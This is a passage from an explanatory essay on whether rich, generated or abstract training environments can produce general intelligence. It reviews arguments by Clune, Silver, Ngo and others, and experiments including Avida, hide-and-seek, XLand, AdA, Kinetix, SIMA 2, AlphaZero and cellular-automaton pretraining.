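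2⁻ᴷ × (the reward the system can expect in that environment)

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts for 1/1,024 as much, so simple environments have the most influence on the score. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. A good definition of intelligence also need not provide a smooth path to it.

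In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune gives two reasons to doubt that engineers could select for general intelligence by testing for it. First, early systems would all score the same. Bacteria would all score zero on an IQ test, so you could not tell which were slightly better. Second, the systems that score best early on may not lead to general intelligence. Microwave ovens came from radar research, and rewarding engineers for slightly faster ways to heat food would probably not have produced them.

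A series of tests that starts with very easy ones would solve the problem of flat scores. To avoid dead ends, its designers would also have to know which early abilities lead to general intelligence. Clune accepts that training towards a chosen target can work when the system is already close to it.

### Rich environments

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and two DeepMind colleagues propose that a simple goal can produce general intelligence if the environment is complicated enough. They argue that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as ways of getting reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger, for example, must recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead thieves.

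"Reward Is Enough" argues that almost any reward would be enough to produce general intelligence. Suppose a system earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and found a company.

Silver and colleagues argue that the environment matters much more than the reward. They note that rewarding a program for winning at Go produced many abilities, but all of them were specialised for Go. They expect general intelligence to emerge from environments closer in complexity to the natural world. Asked which environment would be best, they reply that different environments would produce different kinds of intelligence, and that some form of intelligence should emerge whatever the details.

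Their position is compatible with Shulman and Bostrom's, because an environment can be as complex as nature without resembling it. But their position counts against relying on simple games, because an abstract environment would have to be so varied that specialised tricks stopped working.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The objection is partly fair, because if an environment counts as rich only when success in it requires general intelligence, then the most successful system there will be generally intelligent by definition.

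Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful systems learning by trial and error in complex environments will in practice become intelligent. This could be false. They don't guarantee how quickly it would happen, and they admit that one can construct environments in which learning fails. A rich environment can also reward general intelligence without providing a path to it, as their own example of the squirrel shows. Squirrels have lived in the natural world for tens of millions of years, and one that could invent a nut harvester would have plenty of food, but none has come close to inventing one.

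### Environments that an algorithm generates

Clune proposes that an algorithm, rather than engineers, should keep inventing new environments, along with systems that can cope with them. He agrees that fixed games produce narrow skill. Self-play provides ever stronger opponents, but the rules stay the same, so he thinks no amount of virtual football or Go would produce a system that can drive or write poetry.

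Clune models his algorithm on the way organisms create opportunities for one another. Gazelles allow cheetahs to exist, and cheetahs provide a home for the microbes inside them. Evolution eventually produced human intelligence this way without aiming at it, so his algorithm would not need a definition or test of intelligence either.

Clune and his colleagues built a small version called POET, which trains simulated robots on obstacle courses:

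1. A robot learns to cross a simple course.
2. When it does well enough, the algorithm copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap.
3. The algorithm keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the existing robots.
4. A copy of the best robot for the new course starts training on it, while the others continue on theirs.

POET can also replace a robot that is stuck on one course with one that learned useful skills on another. But it can only vary features such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it will never produce a locked door or a game of chess. Clune therefore wants a "Darwin Complete" generator, one that could in principle create any possible learning environment.

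As a first step, Clune's team built a neural network that generates training data for another network. Its output taught a student network to recognise handwritten digits four times faster than real examples, although the images looked nothing like digits to people. Training data evidently doesn't have to resemble what the system is learning about. However, the team improved the generator by testing student networks on real digits and adjusting the images based on the results. This method requires a good test of the ability being taught, and Clune says we don't have one for general intelligence.

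He leaves open how to score a generator that has no target. He also suggests that restricting the generator to worlds with physics like ours might help, because this would narrow the search and make the skills more useful in our world. Resembling nature could therefore help even if it is not essential.

Clune argues that generating intelligence from scratch is the only approach we know to be possible, because evolution has already done it. He thinks it is more likely to succeed first than the usual approach of designing each part by hand, but he is very uncertain. Because of the selection effect, we can't infer from evolution's success how often such an algorithm would work.

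### Easy and hard paths

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out two hypotheses about how common suitable environments are. He distinguished between how much better a generally intelligent system would do in an environment than a narrow one, and how easily training would produce the general system. In a fitness landscape, the first is the height of the peak for general intelligence, and the second is the shape of the slopes below it.

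According to the **easy paths hypothesis**, many environments reward general intelligence and let ordinary training reach it through gradual improvements. According to the **hard paths hypothesis**, such environments are rare, even among complicated ones that combine many tasks. If so, training in most environments would not progress beyond narrow skills.

Ngo assumed that future training methods would resemble those of the time, which adjust a system in small steps. A perfect search method, by contrast, would find the best system even if no series of small improvements led to it. He also assumed that engineers would build few assumptions into their systems, so that what a system learned would depend mainly on its environment.

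Ngo thought the history of AI was a good reason to take hard paths seriously. Programs have mastered chess, Go and the strategy video game StarCraft without general intelligence, although researchers once expected that playing chess well would require something like it. He concluded that anyone who claims to know which tasks would produce general intelligence should explain why they are more likely to be right than those researchers were.

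One reader replied that a lack of good algorithms and computing power had held the field back, not a lack of environments. The reader noted that researchers already had programs that implemented the rules of Go, and still had plenty of unsolved Atari games. Ngo answered that being stuck on existing tasks does not show that those tasks lead to general intelligence. He asked whether researchers would know what to do with 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If they would not, environments would become an obstacle later. He conceded that there was a much weaker case that environments were already an obstacle.

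### Why training can produce narrow skill

Ngo's second argument is that training rewards only performance on the tasks engineers set. Large neural networks can memorise even random answers, so a high score need not reflect understanding. A system trained on 10,000 addition problems could get them all right by memorising the answers. If it instead had to add any two six-digit numbers, there would be about 810 billion possible problems. Learning a general method would then be much easier than memorising the answers, but the system would still learn only addition.

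In a podcast interview about AI safety with Filan (2022), Ngo described three conditions that make memorising insufficient. A system might face a wide range of environments, have to act coherently over a long time, or have very little data on each new task. In each case, it has to generalise from limited experience. Building these conditions into a training environment might improve it, but none of them guarantees that training will find a general solution.

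Engineers can also discourage memorising through regularisation, a set of techniques that stop a system from fitting its training examples too closely. Ngo expected this to help but doubted that anyone knew how much. Regularisation mostly helps systems handle new examples of the same task. People make a much bigger leap when they do advanced mathematics, which our ancestors were never selected for.

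### Giving animals as many neurons as people

Human evolution might seem to show that suitable environments are common, because nobody designed ours. Ngo replied that ours is a selected example, as Shulman and Bostrom had argued. He thought it might still be good evidence for easy paths if we looked closely at our ancestors' circumstances and found nothing special about them. But he easily found ten things that might have mattered:

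- large groups
- the energy in meat, especially cooked meat
- the need to coordinate when hunting
- sexual selection, including the possibility of infidelity
- a long childhood and close ties with parents
- the benefits of teaching
- the benefits of noticing when others break rules
- dexterous fingers
- a voice capable of speech
- sharp senses.

Some of these features would be easy to include in a training environment if engineers knew they mattered. Finding out by trial could take many training runs, because ten features can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and Ngo expected his list to be incomplete. Several features may have mattered only because they helped to support a large brain, in which case engineers could ignore them.

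To set aside the weight and energy demands of large brains, Ngo imagined giving another species as many neurons as people have, without making its brain heavier or requiring energy to run it. Its body stays the same, but the structure and content of its brain can evolve for a hundred million years or so, with no humans around to interfere. The more common easy paths to general intelligence are, the more species should reach it.

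Ngo expected that almost all species would gain some narrow abilities, since extra intelligence would no longer have a downside, but that most would never discover scientific laws. Some are too solitary to benefit from language, and others can't handle complex tools. A predator might quickly become so good at catching prey that more intelligence would not help.

The thought experiment mainly helps separate the supply of neurons from the reasons to use them. Its result is Ngo's guess, so it is not evidence by itself. Pilot whales are a partial real example, since they have more neurons in the neocortex than people do but have not developed science. However, they still have to feed those neurons, and they have had much less than a hundred million years.

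The animals' fixed bodies also make the test harder than the one engineers face. A dolphin can't grow hands, but a programmer can let a system do anything the software allows. Ngo answered that software doesn't allow very much. Even the best video games are a long way from letting players use objects as flexibly as people use real ones.

He also pointed out that the thought experiment is still partly subject to the selection effect. Even if many animals did become intelligent, the cause might be something they share with us but a computer would lack. One candidate is the small capacity of DNA. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify every connection in the brain. Brains may therefore have had to evolve to learn general rules, while an artificial network with plenty of storage could rely on many separate tricks.

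### Language and GPT-3

Another reader replied that engineers can avoid one of evolution's hardest problems. Speaking is of little use unless others can understand, and vice versa, so the two abilities had to evolve together. An AI system can start in a world already full of human language. Ngo agreed and changed his essay to say so.

He was less sure that language would be enough. For example, he suggested that a system might need to read thousands or millions of scientific theories before it could invent good new ones rather than repeat those it had read, and human history may not provide that many.

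OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which learned by predicting text, had just shown that one system could do many different tasks. Rohin Shah, who summarised Ngo's essay for an AI alignment newsletter, had thought hard paths plausible and so had expected AI to take longer. He wrote that GPT-3 had moved him towards thinking that the environment would not be too hard to design. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. But he also thought GPT-3 was arguably unable to reason, and he took this as weak evidence that text prediction was another task a system could do well without general intelligence.

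The reader who had raised the point about language blamed GPT-3's design instead, and expected a better design trained on the same text to become generally intelligent. Ngo thought more powerful designs might well reason better, but he did not expect engineers to succeed by building in a special tendency to reason. Comparing these explanations would require changing the design while keeping the text the same, and then doing the reverse. Later language models reason far better than GPT-3, but their developers changed both the design and the text.

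Silver and colleagues had a different reason for doubting that text is enough. They argued that a fixed dataset is enough only for problems that people have already largely solved within it, so a system must act and learn from the results to discover very different solutions. On this view, text could still be a good starting point.

### Ngo's later views

By 2022 Ngo was putting more emphasis on scale. He told Filan that neural networks had kept improving for about 70 years as researchers used more computing power, with relatively few big changes to the algorithms. He therefore thought it plausible that continuing this trend could lead to general intelligence, but he remained very uncertain about how much the algorithms would have to improve.

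After leaving OpenAI, he told the physicist Steve Hsu that when he worked at DeepMind, its leaders believed intelligence required experience of acting in an environment through a body, and very few people there worked on language. He said some teams hoped to extend the success of self-play by putting many agents together in increasingly complex simulations. The success of language models since then is good evidence against the claim that intelligence strictly requires embodied experience, but it does not show that such simulations could not have worked.

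Ngo also told Hsu that robustness and autonomy seemed to be taking longer than people had expected. Someone who runs a company has to make good decisions for months or years while clever people try to cheat them. Ngo expected how long AI systems can match people to grow gradually over the next 10 to 15 years, but said he would not be surprised if larger systems suddenly solved the problem. If systems trained on text turn out to need special practice at work like running a company, that would fit hard paths better than easy ones.

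### What each hypothesis predicts

The two hypotheses make different predictions about transfer to tasks unlike those in training.

| Experiment | Prediction of easy paths | Prediction of hard paths |
|---|---|---|
| Train ever larger systems in many demanding environments | Transfer becomes wide in many of them | Training scores rise, but transfer stays narrow in most |
| Keep the system and computing the same but change the environment | Many environments work about equally well | A few work far better than the rest |
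| Add more tasks of the same kind | Systems increasingly manage other kinds of task | Systems improve mainly at that kind of task |

The hard paths and easy paths hypotheses don't depend on whether suitable environments resemble nature. Hard paths could be true even if a set of abstract rules is one of the rare suitable environments, and easy paths could be true even if simple games never work. Shulman and Bostrom's claim requires only that some abstract environment produces general intelligence at a reasonable cost. To support that claim, a system trained only on formal rules would have to become good at tasks unlike its training, such as dealing with people or physical objects. Silver and colleagues would expect this transfer to grow with the complexity of the environment, and Clune would expect it to keep growing only if the environments keep changing.

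"Many" and "rare" are also vague, because nobody has a natural way to count possible environments. Almost all randomly generated environments would be useless, but engineers choose theirs deliberately. AI forecasts should therefore depend on whether engineers are likely to try an environment that works.

Successful experiments are easier to interpret than failed ones, but the strength of the evidence from a success depends on what the environment contained. If formal rules alone produced wide transfer, that would be strong evidence that general intelligence requires little from its surroundings. Success with text written by people would be weaker evidence of this.

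## Digital organisms and agents raised in simulated worlds

Researchers have evolved or trained systems in artificial worlds for decades. Most had learned nothing from human data beforehand. The experiments are small compared with natural evolution, but they show which features of an environment help a system learn and how far its skills carry over to new tasks.

### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

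Avida is a program in which very short programs copy themselves and compete. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to study how evolution could produce an ability too complex to appear in one step. Each digital organism was a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and the world had room for 3,600 organisms. Copying errors changed, inserted or deleted instructions. Each new copy overwrote a neighbour or its parent.

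Organisms could earn extra energy by performing any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Energy let an organism run more instructions and so copy itself sooner. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Performing it multiplied an organism's energy by 32, while each of the two easiest operations doubled it. The ancestor could copy itself but could not perform any of the nine operations, and no single mutation would have let it perform even the easiest.

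Lenski and colleagues varied which operations earned energy and let each population evolve for the equivalent of almost 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

| Operations that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations that could earn energy only from EQU failed even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length, so an unguided search could test almost none of them. Fifty failures make a success rate above about 6% unlikely, but they do not prove that success was impossible.

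EQU earned the same reward in every case, and only the rewards for the steps leading to it changed. Removing those rewards took away the slopes of the fitness landscape without lowering its peak.

Populations could evolve EQU even when some mutations along the way were harmful. Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared after 111 steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU disabled one of the easiest operations and more than halved the organism's fitness, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation of this kind. The path to EQU also did not have to pass through any particular simpler operation. The researchers tried all 36 ways of withdrawing the reward for one or two of these operations, and EQU evolved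 at least once in each.

These results support the idea behind Non-hard Intelligence, that a complex ability evolves much more easily when the stages leading to it are useful. But Lenski and colleagues chose the rewards knowing that simpler operations could serve as parts of EQU. They answer that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, so providing them is not cheating. That is a good reply for biology, but it doesn't help engineers, who have no such list of stages for general intelligence. The experiment also didn't test transfer, since the researchers examined only the nine operations.

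### Hide-and-seek and competition

When agents compete, their opponents can provide the intermediate steps. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a 3D space with walls, boxes and two ramps, and could grab objects or lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, at each moment, the hiders scored 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite.

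The agents shared a small neural network, with 1.6 million parameters, which learned from scratch by self-play. They earned nothing for touching a box or ramp. Even so, six strategies appeared in turn:

1. Seekers chased, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
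4. After another 10 million, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
5. After about 380 million games in all, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
6. Hiders began to lock the spare boxes before they built.

Baker and colleagues had expected locking ramps to be the last strategy. Riding a box worked only because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was gripping.

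An agent that has mastered a fixed task has nothing more to learn from it, but here each team's successful strategies gave the other team new problems to solve. Baker and colleagues compared this with rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents rewarded this way moved the boxes a great deal when only box positions counted as unfamiliar, but much less when everything they could observe counted. Researchers using this reward would therefore have to decide in advance what was worth exploring, while competition led the agents to useful objects without that guidance.

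But competition did not supply new problems forever. Baker and colleagues doubt that the game as they built it would produce a seventh strategy, which fits Clune's view that self-play under fixed rules leads to narrow skill. Fewer than six strategies appeared when the researchers made the layouts less random.

To test transfer, the researchers trained the agents further on five new tasks with the same controls and kinds of objects. They compared these agents with some that had no earlier training and others that had trained on the reward for unfamiliar situations.

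| New task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box, then return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order that the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went out of sight on each side | Slightly worse than the agents trained on unfamiliar situations |
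| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as new agents, but slightly slower to reach it |

The result for shelters is especially discouraging. The network had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games, yet it learned to build one around a cylinder more slowly than a network that had never built anything. Baker and colleagues suspect that its skills had become too entangled for further training to reuse them separately with ease. They think the three better results came from useful representations of objects rather than reused skills.

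### XLand and changing games

DeepMind tried to produce wider skills by changing the games as well as the opponents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a program that generates 3D landscapes and games to play in them. Each player's goal combines simple relations, such as holding, seeing or being near something, with "and", "or" and "not". Hide-and-seek takes only one relation per player, because the seeker has to see the hider and the hider has to avoid being seen. More complicated goals give a player several ways to score.

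A game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and a player scores a point for each step in which its goal is met. The agent sees a first-person view of the world and a description of its own goal. It doesn't see its score or the other players' goals, so it has to judge for itself whether it has succeeded.

The agents learned from scratch by reinforcement learning over five generations. Each later generation began by imitating the best agent so far and also played against earlier winners. The final agent had trained on about 700,000 different games.

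Most randomly generated tasks teach an agent nothing, because they are too easy or too hard. The system therefore tested each proposed task and kept it only if the agent clearly did better than random actions would but had not yet mastered it. The first two generations of agents also earned rewards for reaching a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. Without these two methods, agents that started from scratch learned nothing useful. In a later generation, removing task selection reduced performance by about 65%. As in Avida, progress required a suitable series of problems as well as a rich world.

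The final agent scored at least one point on 95% of the tasks held out from training, including every task a person could have solved. Most of the remaining tasks were impossible because they required the agent to make an opponent hold something or stand in a particular place. But one point out of a possible 900 is a low bar. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference score, which came from other trained agents, not from people or perfect play.

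Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand, some unlike anything in training. In one, the agent had to reach an object on a higher floor without a ramp, although every training world had a way up. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge of the higher floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. The researchers acknowledge that the agent may only have been moving things around at random until something useful happened, but it recognised the solution when it appeared.

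The agent failed at some tasks. It fell into a chasm and could not get out, probably because no training world had contained a place without an exit. It could not build several ramps in a row. It also failed to lead a player that was following it onto a particular floor, which required working out what the other player was doing.

After 30 minutes of further training on individual hand-made tasks, the agent's average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum. New agents given the same training reached only 9%, though 30 minutes is very little time to learn from scratch. The agent transferred its skills much better than the hide-and-seek agents did, and the variety of games it had trained on is a likely reason. But the hand-made tasks used the same controls, kinds of object and relations in the goals as its original training.

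### AdA and learning within a few attempts

The XLand agent mostly had to succeed on the first attempt or go through more training. People can usually work out an unfamiliar game in a few tries. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained a successor, AdA, to do the same.

The team added rules to XLand that change what objects do. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent often could not see the rules, so it had to experiment. Combining the wrong objects could make the goal unreachable for the rest of that attempt. The new version had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

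In training, AdA had between one and six attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world reset after every attempt, but the agent kept its memory, which rewarded it for finding things out early and using them later. During tests its parameters stayed fixed, so whatever it learned about a new task was in its memory.

AdA also started from scratch, although for the first 4 billion steps it learned partly from a smaller agent trained in the same way. The single-player version had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps, about 420 years of play at normal speed. Its tasks came from a pool of 25 billion.

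Given more attempts, AdA improved its score on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did, though the comparison is imperfect because the players complained of lag in the controls. AdA failed at a few tasks that people solved, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. It also solved a few that people failed, probably because these required difficult control of movement.

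A second version of AdA, trained partly on two-player tasks, learned to divide the work with its partner. It earned rewards only when the pair reached their shared goal, not for cooperating.

The team then varied the size of the model and the supply of tasks:

- **Model size.** They increased the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million parameters. Scores rose, most of all on the tasks where AdA was weakest and when it had several attempts. But without a smaller agent to learn from at first, a model with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million.
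- **Number of tasks.** Agents that trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents that trained on 200 million. The larger of two models gained more from the extra tasks.
- **Complexity of tasks.** With simple tasks, making the model larger helped less, even when the number of tasks was the same.

The result for the number of tasks suggests that a large network can fit even 200 million tasks too closely, which supports Ngo's worry about memorisation. The result for complexity fits the expectation of Silver and colleagues that richer environments produce wider ability. But both results concern improvement within XLand. In early tests, human demonstrations helped AdA with some tasks but could not make up for situations missing from its training.

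### Kinetix and changing bodies

In XLand the agent always controls the same kind of body, but *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) varies the body too. Its puzzles are two-dimensional and made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls every motor and thruster, and has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from anything red. Puzzles with this goal include walking robots, cars, grasping arms and pinball.

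The University of Oxford group trained an agent from scratch on tens of millions of random puzzles, for 5 billion steps in all. They chose puzzles by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the agent's attempts that succeed. A puzzle the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 5% of the time scores about 0.05, and one it always or never solves scores 0. A method similar to the one that chose AdA's tasks worked no better here than picking puzzles at random.

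Matthews and colleagues tested the agent on 74 hand-designed puzzles. Without practice, it solved most of the small ones and some of the medium ones. Progress on the largest was slow and uneven. Random puzzles with many parts seem more likely to be impossible, so the agent can learn from a smaller share of them.

When trained on a single puzzle, the pretrained agent usually learned faster than a new one. In one puzzle, a car must first drive away from its target to build up enough speed to jump a gap. A new agent never reached the target in a billion steps, because every move in the right direction reduced its reward at first. The pretrained agent already succeeded about 5% of the time, and a little practice made it reliable. General training had given it a starting point that it could improve on in small steps. But Matthews and colleagues saw this on only two of the 74 puzzles.

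### Generated worlds and pretrained agents

In all these experiments, people wrote the rules that generate the world, so an agent could meet only what those rules allowed. DeepMind has also been developing neural networks that generate the world instead, and described early versions in 2024. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced *Genie 3*, a model that turns a written description into a scene a user can explore in real time. According to The Decoder, DeepMind called such models a "key stepping stone" towards artificial general intelligence because they could give agents an unlimited series of training environments.

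Genie 3 can simulate a much wider range of subjects than XLand, but it is a less reliable training environment. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* lists as limitations a narrow range of actions for agents, sessions of only a few minutes, and difficulty simulating several independent agents. The last limitation would hinder an experiment like hide-and-seek, where the new problems came from other agents.

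DeepMind released a preview of Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. This seems inconsistent with the "few minutes" in the Genie 3 announcement, and news.at's *Genie 4* notes that DeepMind gave no maximum session length. According to news.at, DeepMind acknowledges that objects can change during longer sessions or after several edits, and that complicated physics still needs work.

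Two minutes is as long as a game in the first XLand, so it would be enough for tasks of that kind, but it is too short for much of what AdA could do. When the Adaptive Agents Team gave AdA a longer memory and trained it with up to 24 attempts per task, it kept adapting for more than 30 minutes. An agent also cannot discover the rules of a world by experiment if objects change for no reason.

TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation. The seekers that rode on boxes did this even in a carefully hand-written simulator. But the objection applies mainly to skills meant for the physical world. An agent could still learn to experiment or plan in a world with inaccurate physics, as long as that world behaves consistently.

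The agent that DeepMind has tested in these worlds did not start from scratch. SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, describe an agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a version of Google's Gemini model, which had already trained on large amounts of human text and images. Its further training had three parts:

1. It learned to imitate recordings of people playing games, together with written instructions for what they were doing.
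2. It also learned from a smaller set of examples to which another Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue.
3. It then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks with results that software could check.

SIMA 2 receives the same screen images as a human player and uses a keyboard and mouse. It trained in seven commercial games and three research environments. It succeeded at tasks there about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players, although it was weaker at combat and gathering resources. Some tasks had a three-second limit, so the human scores partly reflected speed.

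The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 in games it had not trained on, including Minecraft and ASKA, and reports that it generalised well. Minecraft is so popular that Gemini had probably learned a lot about it from text and pictures. ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, is a better test because Gemini had probably learned less about it. SIMA 2 could also follow instructions in realistic scenes from Genie 3, though the team judged this by observation rather than measured scores.

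In a new world, SIMA 2 could keep learning without more human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, another judged SIMA 2's attempts, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. This process resembles the endless supply of new tasks Clune hoped for, but it draws on human knowledge to decide which tasks are worth doing and whether an attempt succeeded.

Much of SIMA 2's flexibility comes from its pretraining. The game recordings were in English, yet SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French, German or Mandarin, and it interprets an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. SIMA 1, which learned language only from descriptions of play, could not go beyond their vocabulary. Genie's worlds also depend on recorded data, because such models learn how objects behave from examples. SIMA 2 is therefore good evidence that an agent can use knowledge learned from people to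 act in a simulated world, but it offers little evidence about what such a world could produce by itself.

### How general the from-scratch agents became

None of the agents that started from scratch came near general intelligence. The best could handle new combinations of familiar parts. AdA went furthest, since it could work out rules it hadn't been told. But its tests all used the same controls and basic kinds of object, and no XLand agent had to read text or use an unfamiliar interface.

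Gaps in the training worlds explain many of the failures. The XLand agent had never encountered an inescapable hole, and AdA had rarely needed to use one object to move another. Adding these situations would probably fix those particular failures, but researchers would then have to keep predicting what an agent will need. Generating tasks at random only partly avoids this problem, because a growing share of random tasks may be impossible or useless as worlds become more complicated.

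The results so far fit the hard paths hypothesis somewhat better than easy paths, since training produced skills that applied mainly to worlds like the training world. This evidence is weak because the experiments were small. A common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training step gives about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AdA. The largest language models of 2026 probably took about six million times as much. The rule leaves out some of the work of acting and processing images, but even if AdA took ten times the estimate, those models would probably still have taken about 600,000 times as much.

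Developers have reasons to spend that computing on pretrained models instead. The SIMA Team contrasts SIMA 2's performance in new worlds with the brittleness of early agents that learned from scratch, and an agent trained on human data doesn't have to rediscover language and common sense. Pretraining makes sense for anyone who wants a useful agent soon, but it doesn't show how general an agent like AdA would become with a million times more computing. AdA's results suggest that a larger model would need many more tasks, and more complex ones, to benefit fully.

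## Training on abstract rules without human data

XLand still imitates the physical world to some extent, and Shulman and Bostrom thought such imitation might be unnecessary. Researchers have also trained systems on formal rules alone, by having them play board games or predict sequences generated by simple rules.

### AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without studying any human games. It started from random play, given only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

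AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the final result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Training repeats three steps:

1. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried.
2. It chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one, and plays both sides until the game ends.
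3. An algorithm adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the choices of the search.

The quantity that training reduces is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln *p*

plus a small penalty for large parameters. Here *z* is the result, *v* is the estimate, and *π* and *p* are the probabilities that the search and the network gave to each move. Suppose the network estimated 0.2 in a game that the player went on to win. The first term is then 0.8², or 0.64. If the search settled entirely on a move to which the network gave 10%, the second term is about 2.30, and it would fall to 0.69 if the network gave that move 50%. Because the network guides the search, each improvement in the network also gives it better moves to learn from.

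With 5,000 specialised chips generating games, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. It then played 100 games against each, winning 28 and drawing 72 against Stockfish, and winning 90 and losing 8 against Elmo. It also discovered for itself the 12 chess openings people play most often.

In board games, self-play avoids the flat early scores that worried Clune, because one of two equally bad players can still win. A program given only the rules of chess could therefore improve from random moves to superhuman play.

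*Learning to Play* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that generality and strength are compatible, though only its learning algorithm was general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the one that mastered chess could not play shogi, let alone do anything outside board games. It received only chess positions and produced only chess moves, and no ability unrelated to chess would have helped it win.

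### Predicting cellular automata

Transfer is easier to test in a network that predicts sequences, because many different tasks can be framed as sequence prediction. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on elementary cellular automata, which are among the simplest systems that can produce complicated behaviour.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. This is Rule 110:

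| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gets its number from the bottom row, since 01101110 is 110 in binary. If we start with a single 1 and treat everything beyond the edges as 0, the first six rows are:

```
00000010
00000110
00001110
00011010
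00111110
01100010
```

Rules in the first class soon make every cell the same, and those in the second settle into a repeating pattern. The third class produces patterns that look random. The fourth, which includes Rule 110, produces intricate structures that are neither repetitive nor random. With the right starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network on each automaton rule, using the design of GPT-2, an early language model. Each network received up to 60 successive rows of 100 cells and learned to predict either the next row or the row five steps ahead. The researchers then froze each network's internal layers and trained new input and output layers on other tasks. If the frozen layers helped with those tasks, they must have learned something useful beyond automata.

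They measured the complexity of each automaton by how many distinct patterns its output contained, and compared this with performance on four tasks.

| Task | Measure of performance | Correlation with complexity | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict squares that change colour in a fixed order | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 | 54% |
| Predict shapes that change colour, turn and move at once | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 | 15% |
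| Choose the best move in Nim, a game of removing objects from heaps | Speed of reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 | 40% |
| Predict the next move in chess games between strong players | Final accuracy | 0.44 | 19% |

Networks trained on more complex automata usually did better, but those trained on some of the most chaotic rules did poorly on the harder puzzle and on chess. Zhang and colleagues conclude that intermediate complexity is best. A uniform automaton leaves almost nothing to learn, while a very chaotic one is too hard to predict. The evidence that performance peaks at intermediate complexity is weaker than the evidence for the overall trend, because it comes from inspecting the plots and from a few chaotic rules.

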